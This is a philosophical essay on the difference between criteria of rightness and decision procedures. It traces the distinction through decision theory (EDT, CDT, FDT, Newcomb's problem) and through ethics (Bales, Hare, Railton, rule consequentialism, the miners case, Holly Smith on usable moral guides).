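# Decision theory as a criterion of rightness and as a decision procedure

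## Standards, procedures and the choice problems that separate them

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. People who work on the subject want it to provide either a *criterion of rightness* or a *decision procedure*, and they often do not say which. A criterion of rightness states the conditions under which a choice is correct, whether or not anyone uses it to choose. A decision procedure is the process, rule or algorithm by which an agent reaches its choices. The two are easy to confuse because a sentence like "pick the option with the best expected results" can serve as either.

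Moral philosophers have long used the distinction, and usually cite R. Eugene Bales's 1971 paper on utilitarianism for it. In decision theory it matters most for puzzles in which agents who choose by an apparently correct standard end up poorer than agents who do not.

Chess is a simple example. Under the rules in ChessBase's *Rules 01*, a player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king so that no legal move would avoid its capture. A move is as good as the result it leads to against the best replies. But nobody could pick an opening move by tracing every continuation to the end of the game. Players instead count material, fight for the centre and put their rooks on open files. Early chess programs similarly scored positions for features like these and cut the search short. The rule about rooks doesn't involve checkmate, but it is a good rule because players who follow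 it tend to win. If a player following it misses a mate in two, the move is still a mistake.

Trying directly to meet a standard can also make a person less likely to meet it. Amanda Askell's *Act utilitarianism*, a short post on the same distinction in ethics, gives the example of a gun with a misaligned sight, where the shooter hits the target by aiming two feet to the right. Another of Askell's examples is meditation. Success might consist in clearing the mind of thoughts, but people who try to clear their minds are worse at it than people who attend to their breath.

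Decision theorists disagree about the standard for a right choice, so they cannot simply test procedures and count successes. Chess players can compare strategies this way because they agree on what counts as winning.

### Expected utility and three theories built on it

The theories in this dispute share a starting point, expected utility: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If dollars measure value, as they will in all the examples here, a ticket with a 10% chance of $200 and a 90% chance of nothing has an expected utility of $20. In symbols, for an act a and possible outcomes o,

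EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

where U(o) is the value of the outcome and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o comes about in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The hooked arrow is where the trouble starts. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, follow the philosopher James Joyce in treating the rival theories as different ways of filling in that hypothetical, with everything else in the formula held in common. Below, V is the value of the outcome and E is the agent's expectation of it.

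*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by the value the agent should expect on learning that she performs them:

EDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | act = a)

The bar in P(o | a) denotes ordinary conditional probability, P(a & o) / P(a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* records an objection from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who held that an agent should not assign probabilities to her own options while deciding between them. If they are right, P(a) has no value and the fraction is undefined.

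*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they would cause:

CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(act = a))

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) is an early statement of the theory. Gibbard and Harper argue that a person weighing an act should consider propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". The computer scientist Judea Pearl later introduced the *do* in the formula. It sets the act directly, updates whatever the act causes, and leaves the agent's other beliefs unchanged, including her beliefs about what led her to act that way.

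*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision function by what would follow, wherever anything computes that function, if it gave that output:

FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities and G is her map of what depends on what. FDT intervenes on the output of a piece of reasoning, whereas CDT intervenes on a bodily movement. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other to read 7336, but someone who imagines the sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about a mathematical function giving an output it does not give, or of how an agent could learn G from experience.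 The FDT formula therefore rests on weaker foundations than the CDT one.

In most of life, all three formulas pick the same act. They can differ only when something is correlated with the agent's choice without being an effect of it.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard case in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing otherwise.

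| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On EDT, the agent treats each choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. Learning that she takes it alone would make her 99% confident that it is full, so the expected payoff of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Learning that she takes both would make her 99% confident that it is empty, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. On EDT she should therefore one-box, by a margin of $979,000.

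On CDT, nothing she does now can alter what is in the box. Let p be her probability that it is full. Taking it alone has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both has an expected value of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The expected value of two-boxing is therefore exactly $1,000 higher for every value of p, even if she is nearly certain that the million is there.

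FDT reaches the same figures as EDT, $990,000 against $11,000, by another route. The predictor worked from a model of the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning came out differently, the prediction would too (99% of the time). The agreement with EDT ends in the *smoking lesion* problem. Imagine a world where a lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. On EDT she should abstain, because taking up smoking would be bad news about the lesion. On CDT and FDT she should smoke: the lesion is not a model of her reasoning and does not depend on what she decides. (There are versions of EDT that allow her to smoke, but they have her two-box in Newcomb's problem as well.)

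The payoff table shows the conflict. In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, and this holds for every agent, whatever is in her box. But one-boxers nearly always end up in the top left cell and two-boxers in the bottom right, so over many plays one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

### Seeing the money first

In Gary Drescher's 2006 version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the case for one-boxing cannot rest on the agent's ignorance of their contents. The predictor has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she does see both full, then on CDT she should still take both, and on EDT she now should too, because her choice gives her no further evidence about a box she can see into. On FDT she should still leave the $1,000. Most people find that strange, and Yudkowsky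 and Soares acknowledge the pull of taking both, but they reply that agents inclined to do so will find themselves looking at an empty box 99 times in 100.

A story from Derek Parfit has the same structure, but intuitions about it tend to go the other way. A traveller is dying in the desert, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. A driver offers a lift into the city if the traveller will agree to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend not paying. A traveller who knows this in advance cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves. Many people feel that a rational traveller would pay, including some who would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent and that such intuitions are therefore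 poor evidence. That seems fair, although the traveller would also owe the driver a debt of gratitude, which may partly explain why people feel the traveller should pay.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. A theory of rational choice ought to help people get what they want, yet people who follow CDT in Newcomb's problem foreseeably get about a thousand dollars, while the one-boxers they consider irrational get a million. Gibbard and Harper replied that a good enough predictor who sets out to reward irrationality will make irrational people rich, which doesn't show what is rational. David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, defended the same view in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose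 there was no million to be had.

Lewis did not think this refuted anybody. For a one-boxer, the rational act is the one with the highest expected value given that one performs it, so a choice that an agent can expect to go with great riches is rational. No one-boxer could therefore accept that a predictor foreseeably enriches the irrational. Lewis concluded, with regret, that it was a standoff. Yudkowsky and Soares have since pressed the one-boxer's side. They grant that one can rig a case to favour any silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, by having a predictor pay only the people who follow it. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reason. On the causal side, Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, has a two-boxer answer with a different standard of success, on which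 the mark of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, which need not match the wealth she ends up with.

### R_CDT and P_CDT

So far "CDT" has meant both a claim about which acts are rational and a recipe for choosing acts. The two are easy to run together because, as Yudkowsky and Soares remark, one can read each theory's formula as a constraint on the agent's hypotheticals, as advice about what information she needs and how to use it, or as a step-by-step algorithm that a person could follow and a programmer could implement. In a 2019 discussion about decision theory and AI, Ben Garfinkel proposed separate labels. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is the procedure of always choosing what R_CDT calls rational. His impression was that philosophers who say "CDT" mostly mean R_CDT, and that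 people in AI safety mostly mean P_CDT. The labels extend to other theories, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about which one fits FDT.

Someone who accepts R_CDT need not run P_CDT, or want anything else to run it. Suppose an engineer who is convinced of R_CDT has to build a machine that will play Newcomb's problem on her behalf, and the predictor will examine the finished machine before filling the box. R_CDT applies to the act of building the machine, which can causally affect the prediction because it comes first. A machine that one-boxes will bring in $990,000 on average, and a machine that runs P_CDT will bring in $11,000, so by R_CDT she should build the one-boxer. Later, with the boxes filled, the machine forgoes $1,000 by taking only one box, and by R_CDT that act is irrational. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern two acts at different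 times, and only the first can influence the predictor. An agent who can rewrite her own way of choosing is in much the same position as the engineer.

Conversely, a person who thinks R_CDT is false and FDT is the true standard could still use P_CDT to choose a phone contract, since no one is predicting her choice and the theories agree. A believer in R_CDT may also avoid calculating expected utilities for the chess player's reason, which has nothing to do with predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that solving any of the three equations exactly would be intractable for an agent with a realistic model of the world.

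With the labels separate, one can ask whether R_CDT is true without asking whether anyone should run P_CDT. "Why ain'cha rich?" then looks like a good argument about procedures, but its bearing on R_CDT is unclear. If R_CDT implies that people should not run P_CDT, does that count against R_CDT, or is it only an awkward fact about a world with predictors in it? If building a one-boxing machine is right according to R_CDT, why should the machine's one-boxing still count as a mistake? What can a criterion require of an agent who could never work out which act satisfies it? And if an agent is just a program, there may be no choice left to assess once someone has assessed the program.

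## How the distinction was drawn in ethics

Utilitarians separated standards from procedures to answer the complaint that nobody could use act utilitarianism. On this theory, an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more overall well-being, and wrong otherwise. Overall well-being includes the well-being of everyone the act ever affects, however remotely. Ben Eggleston's 2014 chapter *Act utilitarianism* mentions Hitler's ancestors, who could not have known when they had children that they were helping to bring about the Holocaust.

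### The calculation objection

Even someone content to work with probabilities would need a great deal of information. According to Hooker (2020), in *The role(s) of rules in consequentialist ethics*, she would need to know all her options, the possible consequences of each, how good or bad those consequences would be, and how likely they are. The effort of finding all this out can outweigh the benefit. Hooker imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. If he spends months on research and walks in the meantime, losing forty-five minutes every working day, he gives up more than he could gain from choosing the better bicycle.

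People also make mistakes when they calculate in a hurry, and everyone knows that other people's mistakes tend to favour themselves. If we thought others would lie or steal whenever their calculations favoured it, we would spend much of our time guarding our property and would rarely rely on a promise. Hooker thinks each of these problems is enough to rule out calculation as an everyday method, and reports that nearly all consequentialists agree.

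Critics went further and rejected act utilitarianism itself because of such difficulties. R. Eugene Bales collected their arguments in his 1971 paper and in a Polish version, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). Some of the arguments are practical. For example, a person who sees a man drowning and sits down to compare the merits of helping and not helping has in effect decided not to help.

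Other critics alleged an infinite regress. Suppose an agent can do A or B. She can also calculate which is better, so call that C. A consistent utilitarian should then ask whether to do A, B or C. But asking that is a further act, D, whose merits she should also consider, and so on without end.

Richard Brandt asked what would happen if everybody reasoned like a utilitarian. He imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save fuel by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F. He expects nearly everyone to comply. He reasons that a few warm rooms won't affect the war and that the people in them will be much more comfortable, so he heats his to 70°F. If everyone in England reasoned this way, England would lose the war.

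Utilitarians usually replied that they could follow rules of thumb. J. J. C. Smart, for instance, said that a utilitarian will keep promises out of habit when there is no time to think or when thinking isn't worth the trouble. The critics answered that she must still decide each time whether to follow the rule or judge the case on its merits, and that this starts the regress again.

### Bales's reply

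Bales thought that both sides wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts the utilitarian account of what makes acts right must also accept estimating and comparing the consequences of the alternatives as the way to find the right act. His 1971 paper distinguishes an account of "right-making characteristics" (a criterion of rightness) from a "decision-making procedure" (a way of choosing).

1. An account of right-making characteristics identifies the property that all and only right acts have, and that makes them right.
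2. A decision-making procedure is a method for picking out those acts under a description that is of practical use.
3. A theory can provide the account without providing the procedure.
4. Act utilitarianism, as people usually state it, is an account of right-making characteristics.
5. The critics' arguments show at most that estimating and comparing consequences is a bad procedure.
6. So their arguments do not show that act utilitarianism is false.

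Bales illustrates the first premise with Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love them because they are pious. The gods' love may be a perfect sign of piety, but it isn't what makes things pious. On the second premise, "do whatever maximises utility" is a correct answer to the Frenchman's question if utilitarianism is true, but it doesn't help him much, because he wants to know whether that means turning on the gas.

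The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Bales's clearest example is the claim that right acts are those with the property of being right, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. His comparison with physics is a better example, because the claim about right acts also explains nothing, as he more or less admits. A person in a burning building who stops to calculate whether she would survive a jump from an upstairs window will die in the fire. Nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are false, or even that they are no help in coping with the world.

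The fourth premise can be challenged on historical grounds, because Smart had written that act utilitarianism was meant to supply a method of deciding. Bales replied that if utilitarians had overlooked the difference, someone should point it out to them, and that present-day utilitarians need not repeat the error. He could also have cited earlier utilitarians in his support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* quotes Jeremy Bentham as saying that he did not expect anyone to go through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment. John Stuart Mill thought people misunderstood utilitarianism if they took it to mean that they should fix their minds on the good of the whole world. Henry Sidgwick came closest to Bales when he wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not always be the end people consciously aim at.

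Bales also noticed that the critics rely on the criterion they are attacking. When they call a utilitarian procedure self-defeating, they are saying that people who use it fail to pick out the acts that maximise utility. This failure is a fault only if a utilitarian should be trying to pick out those acts.

Bales's treatment of the Frenchman is less convincing. He says the criterion could not make it right for everyone to turn up the heating on the ground that the war effort wouldn't suffer, because if everyone did so, it would. But Brandt also argued, as Bales reports, that if so many others are already wasting fuel that the war will be lost anyway, the Frenchman's restraint will achieve nothing, and he may as well be warm. Each person in England could then be maximising utility, given what the others do, while together they bring about a disaster. Separating the criterion from the procedure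 does not remove this problem, because nobody has miscalculated.

### Two levels of thinking, and Juan's train fare

Bales said little about which procedure a utilitarian should use, beyond advising her to consider what had worked in similar situations and to ask theorists for better rules. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare gave a more definite account, which divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, that upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians to choose which principles to instil and to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Hare thought that an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias could do all its thinking at the critical level, but that human beings should use it mostly in calm moments and distrust themselves if they feel drawn to it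 when tempted.

Hare's two levels do not quite match Bales's distinction, because both levels are ways of thinking and so belong to an agent's decision procedure. The critical thinker aims to meet the criterion of rightness, but an act could meet it even if nobody ever thought critically.

A person who lives mostly at the intuitive level will value friendship and honesty for their own sakes, and feel guilty at the thought of betraying them. Eggleston stresses that such a person does not treat them as tips for finding the act with the best results. But according to the theory, their value (apart from any pleasure they contain) lies in what they lead to. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, had already objected to splits of this kind. He argued that people's motives and values should match, and that modern ethical theories make this impossible, since people who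 are motivated by what those theories count as valuable will fail to achieve it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue ethics* (1998) retells his best-known example, in which you thank a friend for visiting you in hospital and she replies that morality obviously required her to come. Most patients would rather she had come because she liked them.

A utilitarian can agree that a friend should visit you because she likes you. Stocker sees this as the problem, because the friend should then not be thinking about the utilitarian justification for her visit.

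Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, tried to show that such a life can be coherent. He described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living in a way that does the most good but not to any particular method of making decisions. His example is Juan, who does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. If a friend asks how he can justify this when other people need help more, Juan can say that marriages like his make the world better. He doesn't think about this when he buys her a present, but he would try to change his life if he stopped believing it.

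Railton then supposes that Juan and Linda work in different places and see each other every other week. One week she sounds miserable, so he makes an extra trip. The fare would have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, which we can suppose would have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and any damage to the marriage. By the act-consequentialist criterion, Juan's trip is wrong. But he might have needed to be a colder man to stay at home, and such a man would do less good over his life as a whole. Railton concludes that Juan may be right to have a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly, even knowingly.

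In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) doubt that this rescues friendship. They argue that the trouble lies in the conditions governing the relationship, not only in the motives within it. Juan may never think about the general good while he is with Linda, but he stands ready to revise the relationship if it stops serving that good. I suspect few spouses would like this condition. But most people's love also has some moral conditions, since they would leave a partner who turned out to be a murderer. Whether Juan's condition is worse depends on how easily circumstances could trigger it.

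### When the rules are part of the standard

Writers use the phrase "indirect utilitarianism" both for views like Hare's and Railton's and for a quite different family of theories, in which the criterion of rightness is itself indirect. The main example is *rule utilitarianism*, which holds that an act is right exactly when it is allowed by the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted them. Bishop Berkeley put forward an early version in 1712. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes him as saying that the good of mankind determines the rule, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule."

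Hooker defends a modern version of rule consequentialism, and one of his examples shows how it differs from Bales's position. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you, and the truth would only annoy her and make things tense between you, so a lie would have slightly better consequences. Act consequentialists and rule consequentialists can both advise you to have a firm disposition against lying, which would lead you to own up. The act consequentialist would still say that you did the wrong thing, though by a good method, whereas Hooker would say that you did the right thing, because the best rules forbid the lie and those rules are part of what makes acts right.

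Hooker thinks this is an advantage. It seems odd to recommend a procedure and then condemn someone for an act she chose by following it. Act consequentialists usually reply that blame is a separate matter, and that people should blame an agent only when blaming her does good. Hooker points out that this test could make it appropriate to blame someone who both used the recommended procedure and did the right act. He grants that this is consistent, but finds it extremely counterintuitive. An act consequentialist could soften the result by treating use of the best procedure as an excuse, which seems to me natural in the case of the honest employee.

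Rule consequentialists have to explain why someone who cares about consequences should obey a rule when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that his case for the theory starts from its fit with what people already believe about right and wrong, rather than from a commitment to producing the most good. He includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters so that the theory still fits those beliefs in extreme cases. Bales defends act utilitarianism without any such change to the criterion.

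### What a standard is for if it guides nobody

Bales's reply is an effective defence of act utilitarianism's truth, but it will disappoint anyone who wants advice from the theory. If the right act depends on remote consequences that no one can foresee, people may seldom know whether they have acted rightly, and it is fair to ask what use they have for a criterion they can neither follow nor check.

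Part of the answer is that a criterion explains why acts are right. People who know that they should keep promises and help the injured may still want to know what those acts have in common, and why it is sometimes right to break a promise. A true account of right-making characteristics would answer both questions, just as the laws of physics explain the flight of a golf ball whether or not the golfer has studied them.

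A criterion also gives people grounds for criticism, even of rules that everyone follows comfortably. Bentham used the principle of utility in this way. When a senior official called it dangerous, he agreed that it was dangerous to institutions that handed out unearned privileges. This use of the principle matters even if no one calculates utilities in everyday life.

The most important use is in choosing procedures. Bales suggested measuring a rule of thumb by whether its acceptance would increase the number of right acts. This sounds reasonable, but Hooker gives a case in which it goes wrong. One procedure leads to 1,000 acts, of which 990 are the best available and 10 are disastrous. Another leads to 1,000 acts that all fall slightly short of the best. By Bales's measure the first procedure wins 990 to 0, yet the second may well do more good. A consequentialist has reason to prefer it,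 even though by her own criterion everyone who uses it acts wrongly every time. (Some consequentialists therefore apply the test of best consequences directly to procedures, motives and everything else, as well as to acts.)

Choosing a procedure by its results requires some estimate of those results, so the calculation problem returns. But it is milder, because a person can choose a procedure once, without a drowning man in front of her, and can draw on what others have learned. Mill said that people have had the whole history of the species to learn how different kinds of action tend to turn out. That history is good evidence about tendencies, but it doesn't help anyone predict the distant effects of a particular act, such as saving one of Hitler's ancestors.

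### From morality to rational choice

Much of this also applies to theories of how it is rational for a person to pursue her own aims. Hooker's bicycle example is already about that, as is an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund and stop trying to pick winners. As a criterion, expected utility allows for the agent's uncertainty about what will happen, but to apply it she still has to list her options, assign the probabilities and do the sums, and she can run out of time or make mistakes.

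Other parts of the moral debate depend on people sharing a morality. Hooker chooses rules partly by how hard it would be to teach them to everyone, and by how far people could trust each other if everyone accepted them. A theory of individual rationality needs no public code. It can recommend different methods to a careful accountant and her impulsive brother, and nobody has to blame either of them. It is also not a fault in such a theory that its followers favour themselves, though they may have other biases, such as caring too little about next year.

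Newcomb's problem doesn't fit Bales's pattern, however. In his cases, people who try to apply the criterion directly fail to do what it requires, because they are ignorant, slow or biased. An agent who runs P_CDT in Newcomb's problem does what R_CDT requires by taking both boxes, but she gets only $1,000 because the predictor expected her to take both. The closest parallel in ethics is an objection about coordination that Eggleston records. If everyone knew that utilitarians reconsider their plans at every step, nobody could rely on a utilitarian to stick to one. Calculating more accurately would not help the utilitarian, because the loss comes from what other people expect her to do.

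## Objective, subjective and action-guiding standards of choice

Bales's utilitarian judges an act by its actual results, while expected utility depends on the results it might have, given what the agent believes. An act can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Neither standard describes the steps an agent goes through to reach a choice.

Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) defines an act as *objectively right* if it would be what the agent ought to do if she knew all the relevant facts, and as *subjectively right* if it is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe at the time. If I give you a drug that I have every reason to think will save your life, and it kills you, my act was subjectively right but objectively wrong.

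Parfit's definition of subjective rightness depends on what the agent *ought* to believe, so unreasonable beliefs can't make an act subjectively right. Other writers use the agent's actual beliefs, so on their version someone who is irrationally certain that a horse will win may act rightly in betting her house on it. The formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT contain the agent's probabilities, and can express either version, depending on whether those probabilities have to fit her evidence.

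### The ten miners

A subjectively right act need not be a good guess at the objectively right one. Donald Regan described a kind of case in 1980 that shows this, and Parfit turned it into a story about miners. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) quotes the version that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made well known in 2010. Ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with each equally likely on the evidence, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only one miner dies.

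| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9 |

Almost everyone thinks the rescuers should block neither shaft. Yet the rescuers are certain that this is objectively wrong, because blocking one of the shafts would save a tenth miner. If they wanted the best chance of doing what is objectively right, they would block one of the shafts, and on average four more miners would die than if they blocked neither.

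Unless their evidence is very good, the rescuers should still choose an act that they know is not the best. If p is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p lives on average, which is more than nine only when p is above 0.9. So if the rescuers hear tapping that makes A 80% likely, they should still block neither shaft, although blocking A is now probably the best act.

The blog post *Increasingly Subjective 'Oughts'* (2010) gives a variant with two more options, one sure to save five people and another sure to save only one. The agent knows that both of these, and the option that saves nine, are objectively wrong. But treating the three as equally good would be appalling. She needs to know how far each act falls short of the best, as well as whether it does.

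Kolodny and MacFarlane thought the subjective standard also leaves something out. Pruss (2011) reports their main argument against people who take "ought" to be subjective. Suppose the miners are in fact in shaft A. You say that you ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where they are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." She seems to be disagreeing with you. But if you meant only that your evidence supports leaving both shafts open, what you said was true, and she has not contradicted it.

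A subjectivist can answer that the adviser has given you new evidence, so blocking A is now subjectively right too. This answer is correct about which act to choose, but it doesn't explain why it was natural for her to begin with "No". A better explanation is that you wanted to know which act would be best, and were relying on your evidence only because you couldn't find out. This explanation fits the view of Parfit, who calls objective rightness a moral theory's ideal but says that people deciding what to do, or whom to blame, should be concerned with subjective rightness.

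### Must people be able to use the standard?

The miners case suggests a general argument. A theory of rational choice is meant to help people choose, and they can choose only in light of what they believe. So a standard that depends on facts they don't know fails as a theory of rational choice, however well it describes the best act.

Holly Smith has examined the moral version of this argument more closely than anyone else. Smith, in *Making Morality Work* (2018), starts by defining what it is to use a principle. Slightly simplified, an agent can use a principle to decide what to do if and only if:

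1. the principle prescribes acts because they have some feature F;
2. she believes that there is an act she could perform;
3. she believes that this act would have F; and
4. if she wanted to follow the principle, these beliefs would lead her to conclude that she should perform the act.

This is usability in the "core" sense. Usability in the "extended" sense also requires the beliefs in 2 and 3 to be true. A woman who posts a cheque to her landlord, not knowing that her account is empty, has used the principle "pay your debts" in the core sense only. The demand that people be able to use a correct theory is therefore stronger if it requires extended usability than if it requires only core usability.

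In a review of Smith's book, Graham (2019) lists four reasons that Smith finds for demanding that a moral theory be usable. Some people think usability is part of the idea of morality, and others think it would be unfair if a successful moral life were not open to everyone. The other two reasons are that a usable morality does more for social welfare and that it leads people to act in the pattern the theory counts as best. The appeal to fairness has little force for a theory of rational choice, since nobody thinks success in business must be open to everyone. The appeal to the concept has more force, because we don't call a rescuer irrational for not knowing where the miners are.

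One response to the demand is to change the standard until people can use it. Another, which Smith calls austere, is to reject the demand and blame any failure to apply the standard on the agent's limitations. A hybrid response keeps the standard and adds guides that people can use. Smith takes the austere line about false beliefs, because no plausible theory can ensure that misinformed people do what it prescribes. She thinks uncertainty needs the hybrid response. The rescuers have no act that they believe is best, so they cannot use the objective standard even in the core sense.

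### Dr. Jill's million options

Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that adding expected utility as a guide doesn't help, though it looks like the obvious choice. He borrows an example from Frank Jackson in which Dr. Jill must treat a patient, John. With Feldman's values in parentheses, drug B will cure John but with uncomfortable side effects (+75). Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely (+100) and the other will kill him (−100), but she can't tell which is which. The remaining option is to leave him untreated (−50). The expected utilities are 0 for A and for C, 75 for B and −50 for no treatment, so she should prescribe B.

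The sums are easy because the example includes all the numbers. Feldman spells out what the doctor would have to do without them. She would list her alternatives, then every possible outcome of the first. For each outcome, she would write down its value and its probability on her evidence and multiply the two. She would then add up the products, repeat the process for every other alternative, and perform an act with the highest total.

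Dr. Jill could not finish the first step. Feldman found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and different doses and combinations give her well over a million alternatives. He takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go, so each alternative has at least thousands of outcomes. In one of them, John takes aspirin, feels well enough to be affectionate to his wife, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Dr. Jill has no idea what number measures the value of that outcome, or how probable it is. Treating the numbers as her own opinions doesn't help, because she has never thought about most of these outcomes and has no opinions about them. Even if she had all the numbers, she could not finish the arithmetic before John died.

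Feldman concludes that expected utility is harder to work out than actual utility, because it involves every outcome an act might have, and the probability of each, rather than just the outcome it would have. Utilitarians such as Smart had replied that rough estimates are good enough. Feldman says that if so, someone who wants to maximise actual utility can make rough estimates too, and the move to expected utility has gained nothing.

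He is right that nobody does these calculations, but his answer to Smart is less persuasive. Rescuers who roughly estimate which act will have the best outcome will block a shaft, while those who roughly estimate expected utility will leave both open. So it matters which standard people are trying to approximate, even if they can't apply either exactly. Dr. Jill can also simplify her task by grouping outcomes according to what happens to John, as long as she has no reason to think that one drug is likelier than another to lead to a future dictator.

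Rough versions of an ideal can be dangerous, though. Morton (2005), reviewing a book by Paul Weirich on rules for nonideal agents, warns that ideal theories sometimes require acts that are within our power but turn out badly unless we follow them with others that are too hard for us. In chess, for example, giving up the queen may be the best move but a terrible one for a player who won't find the next six moves.

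In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Feldman that people are not perfectly reliable at identifying their own probabilities, utilities or even available acts, and so can't reliably identify what decision theory prescribes. But they argue that a theory can still guide people based on facts those people have no access to, and can even guarantee that people act in line with truths they are very uncertain about. This notion of guidance is looser than Smith's, which requires the agent to believe that her act has the relevant feature.

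### The regress of guidance

In *Moral Decision Guides*, Smith (2022) accepts that relatively few people can estimate which act would maximise expected value. She proposes a ranked set of many guides. The criterion of rightness itself ranks first, for agents who know which act satisfies it, and maximising expected value ranks second. Lower guides are easier to use, and the lowest permits everything. An agent should follow the highest-ranked guide she can use. Smith's example is a mayor who wants to cut the city's budget in the least damaging way, but doesn't know whether that means cutting education or public transport. If the mayor can't estimate the damage, she might do what her predecessor did in similar circumstances.

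Two people can follow the same rule but accept different criteria of rightness, and their behaviour will not reveal the difference. Smith imagines Liz, who maximises expected utility because she thinks this is the best available guide to what act utilitarianism requires. Ned may do the same because he thinks that maximising expected utility makes acts right.

The trouble is that the mayor may not know how the guides rank. Smith adds precepts for ranking the guides, maxims for ranking the precepts, "counsels" for ranking the maxims, and so on without end. The agent gets her advice from whichever level is the first at which she is no longer uncertain. The author of The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Look Before You Leap* calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem": someone who is unsure about morality can also be unsure about the rule for people who are unsure about morality, and about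 the rule after that. (A similar regress arises when thinking is costly and an agent has to decide how long to spend deciding.)

Smith admits that her theory gives no advice to a person who is uncertain at every level of abstraction, but she expects such people to be rare. Graham doubts this, and it seems more likely that people become less certain as questions become more abstract. Most of us, for example, have firmer views about lying than about how to rank the principles for ranking rules about lying.

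Graham also thinks that Smith's definition of use is too strict. Suppose you know only that pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing, and a 50% chance of making no difference. If you believe you ought to maximise utility, you will press it, and you will surely have used that belief to decide. Smith's definition implies that you haven't used it, because you don't fully believe that pressing the button will maximise utility. Graham prefers the austere response throughout.

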